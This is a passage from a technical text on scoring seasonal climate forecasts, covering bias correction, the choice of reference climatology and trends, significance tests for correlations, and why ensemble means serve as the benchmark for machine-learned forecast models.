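| Correction | CE, damped ($a=0.5$) | MAE, damped | CE, exaggerated ($a=1.5$) | MAE, exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 1.13 |
| Mean correction | 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.75 | 1.06 |
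| Quantile mapping | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Regression | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Quantile mapping greatly improves the exaggerated forecast but doesn't help the damped one, because the loss from undoing the damping cancels the gain from removing the bias. At lower correlations it makes forecasts worse. It would reduce the CE of an unbiased forecast with $r=a=0.3$ from 0.09 to −0.40. With no correlation, the mapped forecasts have a CE of −1, because they vary as much as the weather does but at random.

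Zhao, Bennett and colleagues (2017) asked *How suitable is quantile mapping for postprocessing GCM precipitation forecasts?* because national weather services were rapidly adopting the method for rainfall forecasts from global climate models. The method is appealing because crop and river models need realistic seasonal rainfall amounts and cannot use an ensemble mean that stays close to normal. If a centre maps the individual members instead of their mean, the average of the mapped members will have smaller anomalies than the observations, but the method does not ensure that they are the right size for the correlation.

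For a single place and season, mean correction never changes the correlation, and regression reverses its sign if the fitted slope is negative but otherwise leaves it unchanged. Quantile mapping can change Pearson's coefficient where the mapping is nonlinear, as it is for skewed rainfall, but it barely changes the order of the forecasts and hence the rank correlation. Over a map, however, a regression that shrinks the forecasts by different amounts at different grid points changes the pattern and therefore the anomaly correlation.

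None of the three methods aims at the median, which is the right target for the MAE when the errors are skewed. A forecaster judged only on the MAE of rainfall would do better to fit the line by minimising absolute errors.

### The case for ignoring correctable errors

The full-size and exaggerated forecasts illustrate the argument for leaving correctable errors out of the verdict. Their CEs are 0 and −0.75, but simple arithmetic turns both into forecasts that remove a quarter of climatology's squared error. A model developer who discarded the exaggerated model in favour of climatology would lose that improvement. This is Mason's case for putting the correlation first.

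Simple corrections also seem to leave a good deal of information unused. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) tested a learned correction on ECMWF's probability forecasts for a few weeks ahead. Over 2016–2024, the corrected forecasts had more skill in every season than both the raw forecasts and those with the operational bias correction. The gain may not carry over fully to seasonal forecasts, which have longer lead times and provide fewer cases to learn from.

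### The case for counting them

The main argument for counting correctable errors, set out in the section on CE, is that users receive the forecast as issued and seldom have the hindcasts to correct it. Even a centre with hindcasts must estimate the corrections from 20 to 30 years of data. In *Statistical correction of tropical Pacific sea surface temperature forecasts*, Tippett, Barnston and colleagues (2005) already named the short histories of model forecasts as an obstacle to correction by regression.

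We can calculate how much this costs. If a regression is fitted to $n$ independent, normally distributed years and then used on many later years, its expected squared error, in units of the observed variance, is

$$(1-r^2)\,\frac{(n+1)(n-2)}{n(n-3)}.$$

The fraction is the price of estimating the averages and the slope. It is 1.09 for 24 winters.

| True correlation | CE with a perfect correction | CE with a correction fitted to 24 winters |
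|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The loss is trivial for El Niño, but at a correlation of 0.3 it removes nearly all of the potential skill. The comparison is slightly unfair to the corrected forecast, because a climatology estimated from the same 24 winters would have a CE of −0.04 on later winters. At a correlation of 0.2, however, the corrected forecast does not beat even that climatology. Still, an uncertain correction is usually much better than none. An uncorrected full-size forecast with a correlation of 0.3 has a CE of −0.40.

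Forecasters who issue probabilities can allow for uncertainty in the fitted regression. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) found that doing so improved the forecasts in all three data sets it examined, increasing both their skill and their reliability, which is how well the stated probabilities match what happens.

The calculation assumes that the bias stays the same, and Risbey and colleagues show that it often does not. They corrected Niño 3.4 forecasts made from 1999 onwards in two ways. The "fair" method subtracted each model's average over 1982–1998, which a forecaster at the time would have known. The "unfair" method subtracted its average over the test years themselves. Between the two periods, the region's observed temperature fell slightly while most models developed warmer biases, so the fair method left biases of up to 1.5°C for some months and lead times.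 In one model, six-month forecasts were about 1°C too warm on average, twice the anomaly that defines an El Niño.

At that lead, the unfair method beat the fair one for eight of the nine models. For four models the difference was already clear at three months, and at six months the unfair method came closer to the observations in about 80% of comparisons. Two models that were among the best after unfair correction were among the worst after fair correction. WMO guidance regards it as good practice to leave out the year being forecast when calculating the average. This hardly helped, even when Risbey and colleagues left out seven years around that year, because the remaining years still come from the test period and contain its bias.

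A shift of this kind cannot change the correlation for one starting month and lead time, since both methods subtract a constant from every forecast, but it does change CE and MAE. If the observed standard deviation is 1°C, a leftover offset of 1°C lowers CE by 1. The correlation can therefore be reasonably high for years while the corrected forecasts that users would have received are worse than climatology.

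A shifting bias can also look like skill. With bias corrections from 1982–1998, the dynamical models beat the regression at predicting the start of El Niños after 1999, but not of La Niñas. When Risbey and colleagues swapped the two periods, the models had the advantage for La Niñas instead. The models had drifted warm in the later period, which helped them predict El Niños, and cold in the earlier one, which helped them predict La Niñas. The test period had only about half a dozen El Niño onsets, too few to distinguish this luck from real skill using the record alone.

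### Does bias damage the correlation?

The remaining argument is that a model's bias and correlation are related, so a score that ignores bias misses a sign of deeper problems in the model. DelSole and Shukla (2010) compared the bias and skill of European seasonal models in *Model fidelity versus skill in seasonal forecasting*. According to Richter and colleagues, they found a robust tendency for models with less bias to have more skill, particularly in the tropical Pacific, but they had only seven models. *How are seasonal prediction skills related to models' performance on mean state* (2010) found a similar result for rainfall, where models that better reproduced the annual average and the seasonal cycle also predicted the anomalies better.

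Kharin and Scinocca (2012), in *The impact of model fidelity on seasonal predictive skill*, tested whether bias itself reduces skill by changing the bias of a single Canadian atmospheric model. Comparisons between different models cannot show this, because a model with less bias may also be better in other ways. They added small corrections to the model's wind, temperature and humidity while it ran, which made its average climate more realistic and generally raised its skill. When they reversed the sign of the corrections, the bias grew and the skill fell. This is the best evidence that bias itself reduces skill, although the model was given the observed sea-surface temperatures instead of forecasting them.

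A plausible mechanism is that rainfall in the central Pacific responds weakly to sea surface temperature below about 28°C and much more strongly above it. A model whose sea is too cold or too warm therefore puts its rain in the wrong places during El Niño, and subtracting an average afterwards does not move the rain. Something similar may affect Europe. O'Reilly (2025), in *Signal-to-noise errors in early winter Euro-Atlantic predictions*, studied 16 current systems whose predictable signal is the wrong size relative to the noise, and linked this to errors in the jet stream and a weak influence of El Niño.

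The relation does not hold everywhere, however. In Richter and colleagues' comparison, models with a larger bias in summer rainfall over the Niño 3.4 region had lower correlations there (r = −0.68 across models), but over the equatorial Atlantic the relation was weakly reversed. When they imposed realistic sea-temperature errors on one model, the correlation for winds over the western Pacific changed by less than 0.05. In part of the tropical Atlantic the error seemed to help, because a sea that was too warm made the rainfall respond more strongly and lifted the signal above the noise.

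Even where the relation holds, it is a weaker argument for counting correctable errors than it appears. If a bias has spoiled a model's response to El Niño, the correlation is already lower, so both ACC and the $r^2$ term in CE include the damage. The $b^2$ term penalises only the leftover offset. DelSole and Shukla's result is thus a good reason for developers to reduce bias inside the model, but a poor reason to lower the score for an offset that the centre will remove before issuing the forecast.

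The uncertainty of corrections is the stronger argument, and it suggests that a centre should apply the correction it will use in operation, estimate it only from years before each forecast, and then calculate CE and MAE. These scores then leave out errors that a forecaster could have removed and count those that would still have affected the user. The centre should also report the correlation, as a guide to what a better correction might achieve. Risbey and colleagues ask modelling groups to publish their raw hindcasts so that anybody can apply the same correction to every model. They note that much of the estimated value of seasonal forecasts to Australian farming rests on hindcasts with the unfair correction, so farmers are likely to get less skill than those studies led them to expect.

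## Which climatology, which trend and how many years: choices that move the scores

A model's scores depend on which years are used to correct its bias and which are used to calculate climatology, the forecast it has to beat. Two people can score the same forecasts against "the long-term average" and reach opposite conclusions because they averaged different years.

### Reduction of error

The coefficient of efficiency (CE) uses the mean of the verification period, which nobody knows until the last year is over. The reduction of error (RE), a score that goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in 1956, now usually takes the mean of an earlier period instead:

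$$\mathrm{RE} = 1-\frac{\sum (f_i-o_i)^2}{\sum (o_i-\bar o_c)^2},$$

where $\bar o_c$ is the average over the calibration period, the years on which the forecaster fitted the model. Let $d$ be the distance between the two averages, in observed standard deviations of the verification period. Forecasting the old average every year then has a mean bias of size $d$, so its MSE is $s_o^2(1+d^2)$, and

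$$\mathrm{RE} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}+d^2}{1+d^2}.$$

RE is higher than CE whenever the average has shifted, unless the forecasts are perfect. Suppose the climate warms by 0.8 standard deviations between the two periods, and a forecaster predicts 0.8 above the old normal every year. The forecasts are right on average but contain no information about individual years. Their CE is 0 and their RE is 0.64/1.64, or 0.39.

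Both numbers are defensible. Continuing to use the old average would have made the mean squared error 64% larger, and a forecaster who worked out the shift in advance deserves credit for that. CE leaves this out because its reference already contains the new average. But the forecaster may only have noticed that recent winters were milder, in which case RE mostly shows that the old average was a poor reference.

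### The dispute over past temperatures

RE and CE can differ greatly. In 1998 Michael Mann and colleagues estimated past Northern Hemisphere temperatures from proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings, ice cores and corals. They fitted their method to measured temperatures for 1902–1980 and checked it against those for 1854–1901. With the 22 proxies that reach back to 1400, the RE was 51%. Bürger and Cubasch (2006), in *On the verification of climate reconstructions*, pointed out that the same check gave a CE of −22% and a squared correlation of only 2%.

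By the formula above, $1+d^2$ is 1.22/0.49, or about 2.5, so the averages of the check and calibration periods differed by about 1.2 standard deviations. A reconstruction that gave the correct 1854–1901 average for every year would have had an RE of 60%. The RE of 51% therefore mainly reflects the difference in level between the late nineteenth century and the twentieth.

The check contains only one slow change, and any series with a trend in the right direction will reproduce it. This weakens the argument for RE that the level matters more than the yearly ups and downs because a thousand-year reconstruction is meant to recover slow changes. Bürger and Cubasch demonstrated the problem with a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of grid points with available data in each year. It had an RE of 46% and a CE of −23%, almost the same as the real reconstruction.

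Bürger and Cubasch also argue that RE and CE began as the same score. Neither Lorenz nor Nash and Sutcliffe distinguished between a calibration mean and a verification mean, and tree-ring researchers introduced the distinction later. In a stable climate, the two means differ only by chance. Bürger and Cubasch therefore split the 127 years from 1854 to 1980 into random halves, 100 times over, for 48 variants of the method. RE and CE then behaved almost identically, and the best variant had an RE of 25%, give or take 7 points.

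Bürger (2007) repeated the test in an article with the same title and again found values around 25%, with the earlier 50% an outlier. He then replaced the proxies with random series containing no information about temperature. Even with random splits, these had an RE of about 10%. He attributes this to persistence, the tendency of neighbouring years to resemble each other, which keeps the calibration and verification halves of a record of only 130 years from being independent. Allowing for this, he puts the skill of the best methods at around 20%. With almost every method, the real proxies still did significantly better than the random series.

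Seasonal forecasters should take the warning about persistence seriously, but random splits suit them less well because a seasonal forecast is always for a year beyond the end of the record. In a warming climate, past and future averages differ systematically, and a random split hides this difference by putting years from both warm and cold decades in each half.

### Leaving out the year being forecast

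Few hindcast records are long enough to set aside an earlier period for climatology. The standard from WMO instead forecasts each year with the average of all the other years, a procedure called cross-validation. With $n$ years, the average without year $i$ is $(n\bar o-o_i)/(n-1)$, and the error of this climatology is

$$o_i-\frac{n\bar o-o_i}{n-1}=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(o_i-\bar o).$$

Every error is larger than the ordinary anomaly by the same factor, $\frac{n}{n-1}$, so the MSE is $\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2 s_o^2$. That is 16% more than the in-sample variance $s_o^2$ with 14 years of data, 9% more with 24 and 6% more with 36.

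About half of the increase corrects a bias in the in-sample variance, which for 14 years is on average 7% below the true variance because the mean was fitted to those same years. The rest arises because a forecast based on the average of only 13 years has an expected squared error 8% above the true variance.

The invented town shows how much the reference can matter in a very short record. Its raw forecasts have an MSE of 1.32°C² whichever reference is used. The "old normal" of 3.5°C comes from an earlier period that was 1°C colder.

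| Reference | MSE of reference (°C²) | Score of the raw forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the same five winters (CE) | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Average of the other four winters | 1.56 | +0.16 |
| Old normal (RE) | 2.00 | +0.34 |

Leaving out a mild winter makes the average of the remaining years slightly colder, and leaving out a cold winter makes it slightly milder. If each year's forecast is the average of the other years, the forecasts therefore have a correlation of exactly −1 with the observations. A statistical model without skill tends to show some of this effect in cross-validation, which can make a slightly negative correlation look meaningful.

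Under the WMO procedure, the centre deletes each year in turn, or a block of three, five or more years centred on it. It then redoes every statistical step with the remaining years, including the average, the bias correction and the category limits, and forecasts the middle deleted year. If neighbouring years are correlated but years two apart are not, the centre must delete three years at a time.

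Cross-validation leaves in place most of the advantage of hindsight described in the previous section, and Risbey and colleagues warn that standard assessments probably overstate the skill forecasters can attain. They point out that even a model with no bias would score differently under fair and unfair methods if the observed climate shifted between the two periods. At leads under three months, this shift caused more of the difference than the models' changing biases did, and at longer leads it caused less.

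Their results also suggest replacing the fixed 1982–1998 average with an average of the 17 years up to each forecast, or of all the earlier years available. Both gave the dynamical models better results without using any later information. But an average over a short window of recent years is noisier, so a forecaster must weigh that noise against an out-of-date normal.

### Persistence as a harder reference

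Climatology is an easy reference forecast to beat where anomalies last for months, as they do during El Niño. The obvious alternative is persistence, which assumes that a recent anomaly will continue. According to the WMO standard, that anomaly must cover a period as long as the forecast and must end before the forecast is issued. For a 90-day forecast made 15 days ahead, it is the anomaly of the 90 days that end 16 days before the target period starts.

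Let $\gamma$ be the correlation between that earlier anomaly and the target, and suppose both have a standard deviation of 1. Climatology then has an MSE of 1, ordinary persistence $2(1-\gamma)$ and damped persistence $1-\gamma^2$. Take a forecast with an MSE of 0.40, for a quantity with $\gamma=0.6$:

| Reference | MSE of reference | Skill score of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 1.00 | 0.60 |
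| Ordinary persistence | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Damped persistence | 0.64 | 0.38 |

*Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* makes the same comparison in general terms. The best linear combination of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, so forecasts measured against it get lower skill scores. According to the paper, the scores of many operational weather forecasts would probably fall if this combination became the standard.

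WMO objects that ordinary persistence is too easy to beat. This holds at moderate values of $\gamma$ but hardly matters at high ones. At $\gamma=0.9$, ordinary persistence has an MSE of 0.20 and damped persistence 0.19. WMO's more important advice is not to use even damped persistence for seasonal forecasts outside the tropics, because the character of the year-to-year variations changes so much between seasons. A mild autumn in Europe, for example, is a poor guide to the winter, so climatology remains the reference.

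The linear regression that Risbey and colleagues used for Niño 3.4 is in effect damped persistence, a forecast fitted to the latest value of the index. It predicts El Niño well, as the models do, so the results look much less favourable to the models than a correlation with the observations would.

### A shared warming trend

Mason points out that two series with trends will probably be correlated even if the forecasts get none of the year-to-year variations right. The size of the effect follows from splitting each series into a straight-line trend and the remainder. If trends in the same direction account for a share $q_f$ of the variance of the forecasts and $q_o$ of that of the observations, then

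$$r=\sqrt{q_f q_o}+r_y\sqrt{(1-q_f)(1-q_o)},$$

where $r_y$ is the correlation of the remainders. With no year-to-year skill, $r_y=0$ and only the first term is left.

Suppose a model correctly reproduces a warming trend of 0.3°C per decade over 36 years, but its year-to-year variations are pure noise. Its scores at two hypothetical places depend on how variable the local climate is.

| | Tropical island | North European town |
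|---|---|---|
| Observed year-to-year standard deviation (°C) | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Forecast year-to-year standard deviation (°C) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Trend's share of observed variance | 52% | 4% |
| Trend's share of forecast variance | 81% | 32% |
| Correlation | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| CE | +0.40 | −0.04 |
| Skill score against the trend line | −0.25 | −0.09 |

On the island, a model that cannot distinguish a warm year from its neighbours has a correlation of 0.65. A trend inside the verification period also raises CE, because it increases the variance that the forecasts can explain. A shift between the calibration and verification periods does not affect CE. Only the last row, which uses the trend as the reference, shows that the noise has made the forecasts worse than a straight line.

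Mason reports that people often recommend detrending, which means fitting a line to each series, subtracting it and scoring what is left. Without this step, spurious forecasts can pass as skilful, and weak ones can look better than they are. The statistician David Stephenson and co-authors add that a score inflated by climate trends is an unreliable guide to future performance. On the island, the correlation of 0.65 depends on the rate of warming and the length of the record, and does not indicate whether next year will be warmer than this one.

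There are also good arguments against detrending. Mason accepts that predicting a trend successfully deserves at least some acknowledgement. A farmer who still plants for the climate of 1990 benefits from a forecast that includes the warming since then, whatever its cause. Risbey, Squire, Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections*, note that climate forecasts draw skill both from their starting conditions and from changing influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gases. Detrending removes much of the skill from the second source and hides any error in the model's trend.

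Fitting a straight line to the whole record makes each year's detrended anomaly depend on later observations that forecasters did not have. Warming is rarely perfectly linear, and over 20 or 30 years the line can also include part of a slow natural swing, such as the change in the Pacific between the two periods that Risbey and colleagues compared.

Mason suggests measuring skill separately for the trend and the year-to-year variations and quoting both, or presenting forecasts against a shorter, more recent climatology. Quoting both is better for scientific comparison. For users, a trend extrapolated from earlier years is a good reference, because the score then measures only what a model adds to a simple forecast they could have used instead.

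### How many years make a correlation significant

A correlation from a short record can differ from zero by luck. The usual test computes

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. A one-sided test at the 5% level asks whether $r$ is higher than a forecast with no skill would reach in 95% of records. Solving for $r$ gives the threshold:

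| Number of independent years | Lowest significant correlation (one-sided, 5%) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.44 |
| 21 | 0.37 |
| 36 | 0.28 |
| 65 | 0.21 |

WMO accepts hindcast periods as short as 15 years, the SEAS5 hindcasts cover 36, and SEAS6 will offer up to 65. The longer record makes weak signals easier to detect, but it also contains more warming. On the invented island, a steady trend would account for 78% of the observed variance over 65 years, compared with 52% over 36.

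The thresholds assume that the years are independent. WMO considers this often reasonable for seasonal anomalies, because one year's anomaly is usually only weakly related to the next. The assumption fails when both series have a trend or other slow variations. By a standard approximation, if the correlation between successive years is 0.5 in both the forecasts and the observations, 36 years are equivalent to only $36\times(1-0.25)/(1+0.25)$, or about 22, independent years. The same problem made Bürger's random series appear skilful.

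### GenCast and the North Atlantic Oscillation

A recent comparison depends heavily on these thresholds. In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025) tested GenCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on ERA5 to predict 12 hours ahead. They fed its output back into it to produce four-month forecasts, starting on 1 November of each year from 2004 to 2024. GenCast has no ocean model, so they set the sea-surface temperatures by adding the 1 November anomalies to the normal seasonal cycle. They compared its December–February averages with those of SEAS5, using 20 ensemble members for each system.

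For the correlation maps, they detrended the data to remove the climate change signal. Average correlations for temperature were 0.62 for GenCast and 0.74 for SEAS5 in the tropics, and 0.25 and 0.28 in the northern extratropics. GenCast predicted the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) better than SEAS5 did. The NAO is the varying pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland, and it strongly affects European winters. Over these 21 winters, GenCast's ensemble mean had a correlation of 0.37 with the observed NAO, which was significant at the 5% level, while SEAS5's correlation of 0.25 was not. (The ensemble means of both systems vary too little, as a later section discusses.) A run with the observed sea-surface temperatures, which forecasters could not have known in advance, reached only 0.42.

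GenCast's result only just reaches the threshold of 0.37. It would fall short of the 0.38 threshold for 20 winters and the 0.43 threshold for a two-sided test on 21 winters. The 95% confidence intervals, about −0.07 to 0.69 for GenCast and −0.20 to 0.62 for SEAS5, largely overlap.

GenCast was also trained on data up to 2018, which includes the start of 15 of the 21 winters. Antonio and colleagues regard these years as a fair test because, during a four-month run, the model receives inputs that were not in its training data. But a forecaster in 2010 could not have used a model trained on the weather of the following eight years. Hindcasts from conventional systems have a milder form of the same advantage, since their developers also knew how those winters turned out.

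Each test compares one system's correlation with zero, so the results do not show that GenCast predicts the NAO better than SEAS5. Correlations of 0.37 and 0.36 would also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Showing that GenCast is better would require testing the difference of 0.12 between the two correlations. Antonio and colleagues tested differences on their maps, with the method described below, but they reported no such test for the NAO.

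### Testing the difference between two correlations

The traditional test converts both correlations with the $z$ transformation and treats them as independent. Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, explain why this is wrong when two systems forecast the same winters. The systems share the same observations and often much of the same signal, so a lucky run of years helps both. Their difference is therefore less uncertain than the traditional test assumes. They recommend a test published by Steiger in 1980, which includes the correlation $r_{AB}$ between the two sets of forecasts:

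$$T=(r_B-r_A)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,R+\frac14(r_A+r_B)^2(1-r_{AB})^3}},$$

$$R=1-r_A^2-r_B^2-r_{AB}^2+2r_A r_B r_{AB}.$$

If the two systems are equally good, $T$ approximately follows a t distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. The test can detect smaller differences when the two sets of forecasts agree more closely.

Siegert and colleagues applied it to summer temperature forecasts for 1993–2009. System A started every year with average soil and snow conditions, and system B started with that year's actual conditions.

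| Region | $r_A$ | $r_B$ | $r_{AB}$ | p-value, traditional test | p-value, Steiger's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Europe | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| North-eastern Brazil | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| Western Africa | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good. In western Africa, a rise of only 0.06 is significant because the two sets of forecasts are otherwise almost identical, though so small a gain may have little practical value. The much larger rise in central Europe narrowly misses significance. Timothy DelSole concludes in lecture slides on the same problem that standard tests may have missed some real model improvements.

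The test can be applied to the NAO correlations for any assumed agreement between the forecasts of GenCast and SEAS5.

| Assumed correlation between the two sets of forecasts | $T$ | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.04 |

The difference would be significant only if the two systems made nearly identical NAO forecasts, which is unlikely because GenCast is a machine-learned model with no ocean component and the other system is a physical model that has one. The data are therefore compatible with GenCast being better than the physical model, equally good or somewhat worse.

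A few more winters of data will not settle the question. If the true correlations were 0.37 and 0.25, and the two systems' forecasts had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it would take roughly 370 winters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Siegert and colleagues estimate that even a rise in NAO skill from 0.1 to 0.4 would take 120 winters to detect. They could detect an improvement in Niño 3.4 forecasts from 0.78 to 0.85 with only 17 years, because the forecasts from the two model versions had a correlation of 0.97 with each other.

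The paired test needs forecasts from both systems for the same years, which are not always available. ECMWF's *Verification methodology* for forecasts a few weeks ahead uses the longest hindcast period available for each system, and cautions that differences in period, ensemble size and starting dates affect the estimates of quality. A system may therefore score higher on such a chart because its years were easier to predict.

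A 5% test will mark about 5% of the points on a map as significant even where nothing has improved. In the experiment with soil and snow, 443 of 6,964 land points showed a significant improvement, or 6.4%. That many would be extremely unlikely by chance if the points were independent, but neighbouring points have similar weather, and Siegert and colleagues estimate that the map contains only about 90 independent areas. A share of 6.4% is therefore well within the range of chance, and the map alone does not show that the better starting conditions helped. The result for north-eastern Brazil is stronger evidence, because the researchers chose their four regions on physical grounds, as places where the soil is likely to influence the summer temperature.

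## Why the ensemble mean is scored and used as the benchmark

Most of the scores quoted so far, including GenCast's correlation for the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), are for ensemble means, because forecast centres score an ensemble by its average and researchers expect a new system to beat the average of an established system's ensemble. These two practices need separate justifications.

### Signal, noise and the number of members

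Suppose that each season's anomaly is the sum of a signal and noise. If we measure anomalies in units of the observed standard deviation, the total variance is 1. Let $S$ be the signal's share of this variance and $N=1-S$ the noise's share. In a perfect ensemble, every member has the same signal as the real season but its own independent noise, so the observed season is statistically indistinguishable from a member.

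Averaging $M$ members keeps the signal and cancels most of the noise, leaving noise with a variance of $N/M$. The ensemble mean therefore has a variance of $S+N/M$. It has only the signal in common with the observations, so its covariance with them is $S$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$r=\frac{S}{\sqrt{S+N/M}}.$$

When we subtract the observation from the forecast, the signal drops out. The error consists of the noise in the observed season, with variance $N$, and the noise left in the ensemble mean, with variance $N/M$. The coefficient of efficiency (CE) is therefore

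$$\mathrm{CE}=1-N\left(1+\frac1M\right)=S-\frac NM.$$

If the noise is normally distributed, the mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.80 times the square root of $N(1+1/M)$. The table gives the three scores for a signal that accounts for a quarter of the variance.

| Members averaged | ACC | CE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.175 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
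| Infinitely many | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Climatology | undefined | 0 | 0.80 |

A single member contains the whole signal, but its mean squared error is 50% larger than climatology's because its own noise adds to the noise of the real season. This is the main reason for scoring the ensemble mean, since a single member's score depends mostly on unpredictable noise.

Averaging the members raises the correlation and reduces the amplitude ratio from 1 to 0.5, the right value for a correlation of 0.5. Damping a single member also reduces its amplitude but leaves its correlation at 0.25, so its CE cannot rise above 0.06.

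The American atmospheric scientist Cecil Leith worked out the theory in 1974 and found that about eight members bring the error of the mean close to its minimum. By the formula above, the squared error is then 12.5% above the limit. J. M. Murphy (not Allan Murphy, who derived the decomposition of CE) tested the idea with a Met Office model in *The impact of ensemble forecasts on predictability* (1988). He made eight 50-day winter forecasts with seven members each, and used an eighth run of the same model in place of the real weather. Under these ideal conditions, the ensemble mean extended the period of significant predictability for daily weather maps by half. Against the real atmosphere, where the model had rather little skill, the mean was on average no better than a single run up to the normal limit of daily forecasting, because averaging removes noise but cannot add a signal that the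 model lacks.

The number of members needed grows quickly as the signal weakens. CE reaches zero when $M=N/S$ and 90% of its potential when $M=10N/S$.

| Correlation of a very large ensemble | Signal share $S$ | Members needed to match climatology | Members needed for 90% of potential CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 11 | about 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 24 | 240 |

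A few ensemble members are enough for El Niño, but for a European winter a ten-member ensemble could score below climatology even with a perfect model.

### Comparing ensembles of different sizes

A system can score higher than another just because it has more members. With the same perfect model and $S=0.25$, going from 10 members to 25 raises CE from 0.175 to 0.22, which could easily be mistaken for a better model. Ensemble size also matters within one system. SEAS5 has 25 members in its hindcasts and 51 in its real forecasts. If the signal share is 0.09, the formula gives a CE of 0.05 for the hindcasts and 0.07 for the forecasts, so the published hindcast skill understates the forecast skill by about a quarter. ECMWF warns of this in its verification notes.

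Guérémy, Déqué and colleagues (2005), in *Actual and potential skill of seasonal predictions using the CNRM contribution*, measured the effect of ensemble size on skill in a French system over 1958–2001. The anomaly correlation for winter rainfall in the tropics was 0.36 with nine members and typically 0.31 with three. For winter temperature over Europe, it was 0.14 with nine members and typically 0.08 with three. The three-member values for Europe ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, depending on which members they averaged.

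A second formula by J. M. Murphy, from 1990, estimates the correlation for any ensemble size without assuming a perfect model:

$$r_M=\frac{\sqrt M\;r_1}{\sqrt{1+(M-1)\,r_{\mathrm{int}}}}.$$

Here $r_1$ is the average correlation of a single member with the observations, and $r_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the average correlation of one member with another. In a perfect ensemble both equal $S$, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For the French figures for tropical rainfall, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.4 for an infinitely large ensemble.

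Comer, Scaife and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation*, used it on the largest ensemble yet from a single seasonal system. They combined several hindcast sets from the Met Office's GloSea into 132 members for each of 23 winters. The ensemble mean had a correlation of 0.44 with the observed NAO, and the formula gives 0.46 for infinitely many members. They conclude that about 100 members would be enough. When they drew 50 members at random, the correlation averaged 0.42, but 95% of the draws fell between 0.30 and 0.53. Two centres running 50 members each, with the same model and winters, could therefore publish quite different correlations.

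The formula can also be used to check claims about ensemble size. Palma, Peraza and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers*, describe a machine-learning model that can generate any number of members. For spring temperature at one grid point near the Tuscan coast, they report that the correlation of the ensemble median rose from 0.07 with one member to 0.49 with 20 and 0.51 with 150. The rise from 20 to 150 members fits the formula, but the single-member value is too low. A correlation of 0.49 with 20 members requires an average single-member correlation of at least 0.11, and the values for 20 and 150 members together imply about 0.3. The member with 0.07 was unusually poor, so the gain from averaging looks larger than it was.

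The adjustment for CE is simpler. Subtracting $\sigma^2/M$ from the measured MSE gives the MSE of an infinite ensemble, where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance among the members, calculated with a divisor of $M-1$. For ten members and $S=0.25$, this gives 0.825 − 0.075 = 0.75. Drawing a random subset of the larger ensemble to match the size of the smaller one also makes the comparison fair.

### The mean as a benchmark for new systems

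The reason to require a new system to beat an ensemble mean is that many machine-learned models in effect forecast one. Expected squared error is smallest at the mean of the possible outcomes, so a model trained to minimise it learns to forecast the average of the possible seasons, which is the signal in the terms used above. A single run of such a model therefore produces a map that corresponds to the mean of a very large ensemble. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) note in *FourCastNet 3* that machine-learned weather models that give a single forecast are often too smooth and closer to an ensemble average than to a run of a conventional model.

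Comparing such a model with one member of a physical ensemble gives it a large advantage. Suppose a network has learned only half of the signal's variance, and a physical model captures all of it.

| Forecast | ACC | CE |
|---|---|---|
| Network with half of the signal | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| Perfect physical model, one member | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Perfect physical model, mean of 3 members | 0.35 | 0 |
| Perfect physical model, mean of 10 members | 0.44 | 0.175 |
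| Perfect physical model, mean of 25 members | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The network easily beats the single member, although the physical model provides twice as much information about the coming season. The scores rank the two systems by the information they provide only when the ensemble mean includes at least four members for ACC and seven for CE.

For forecasts of up to six weeks, *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) rightly compares a single forecast from its machine-learned model with the mean of ECMWF's 101 members, using 102 starting dates between December 2023 and November 2025. For weekly temperature over land, the average correlation three weeks ahead was 0.29 for the new model and 0.35 for ECMWF. Six weeks ahead, it was 0.23 for the new model and 0.18 for ECMWF. ECMWF stayed ahead on rainfall throughout. The temperature gain at six weeks is notable because averaging had already removed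 nearly all the noise from ECMWF's forecast, though two years of forecasts include few kinds of winter.

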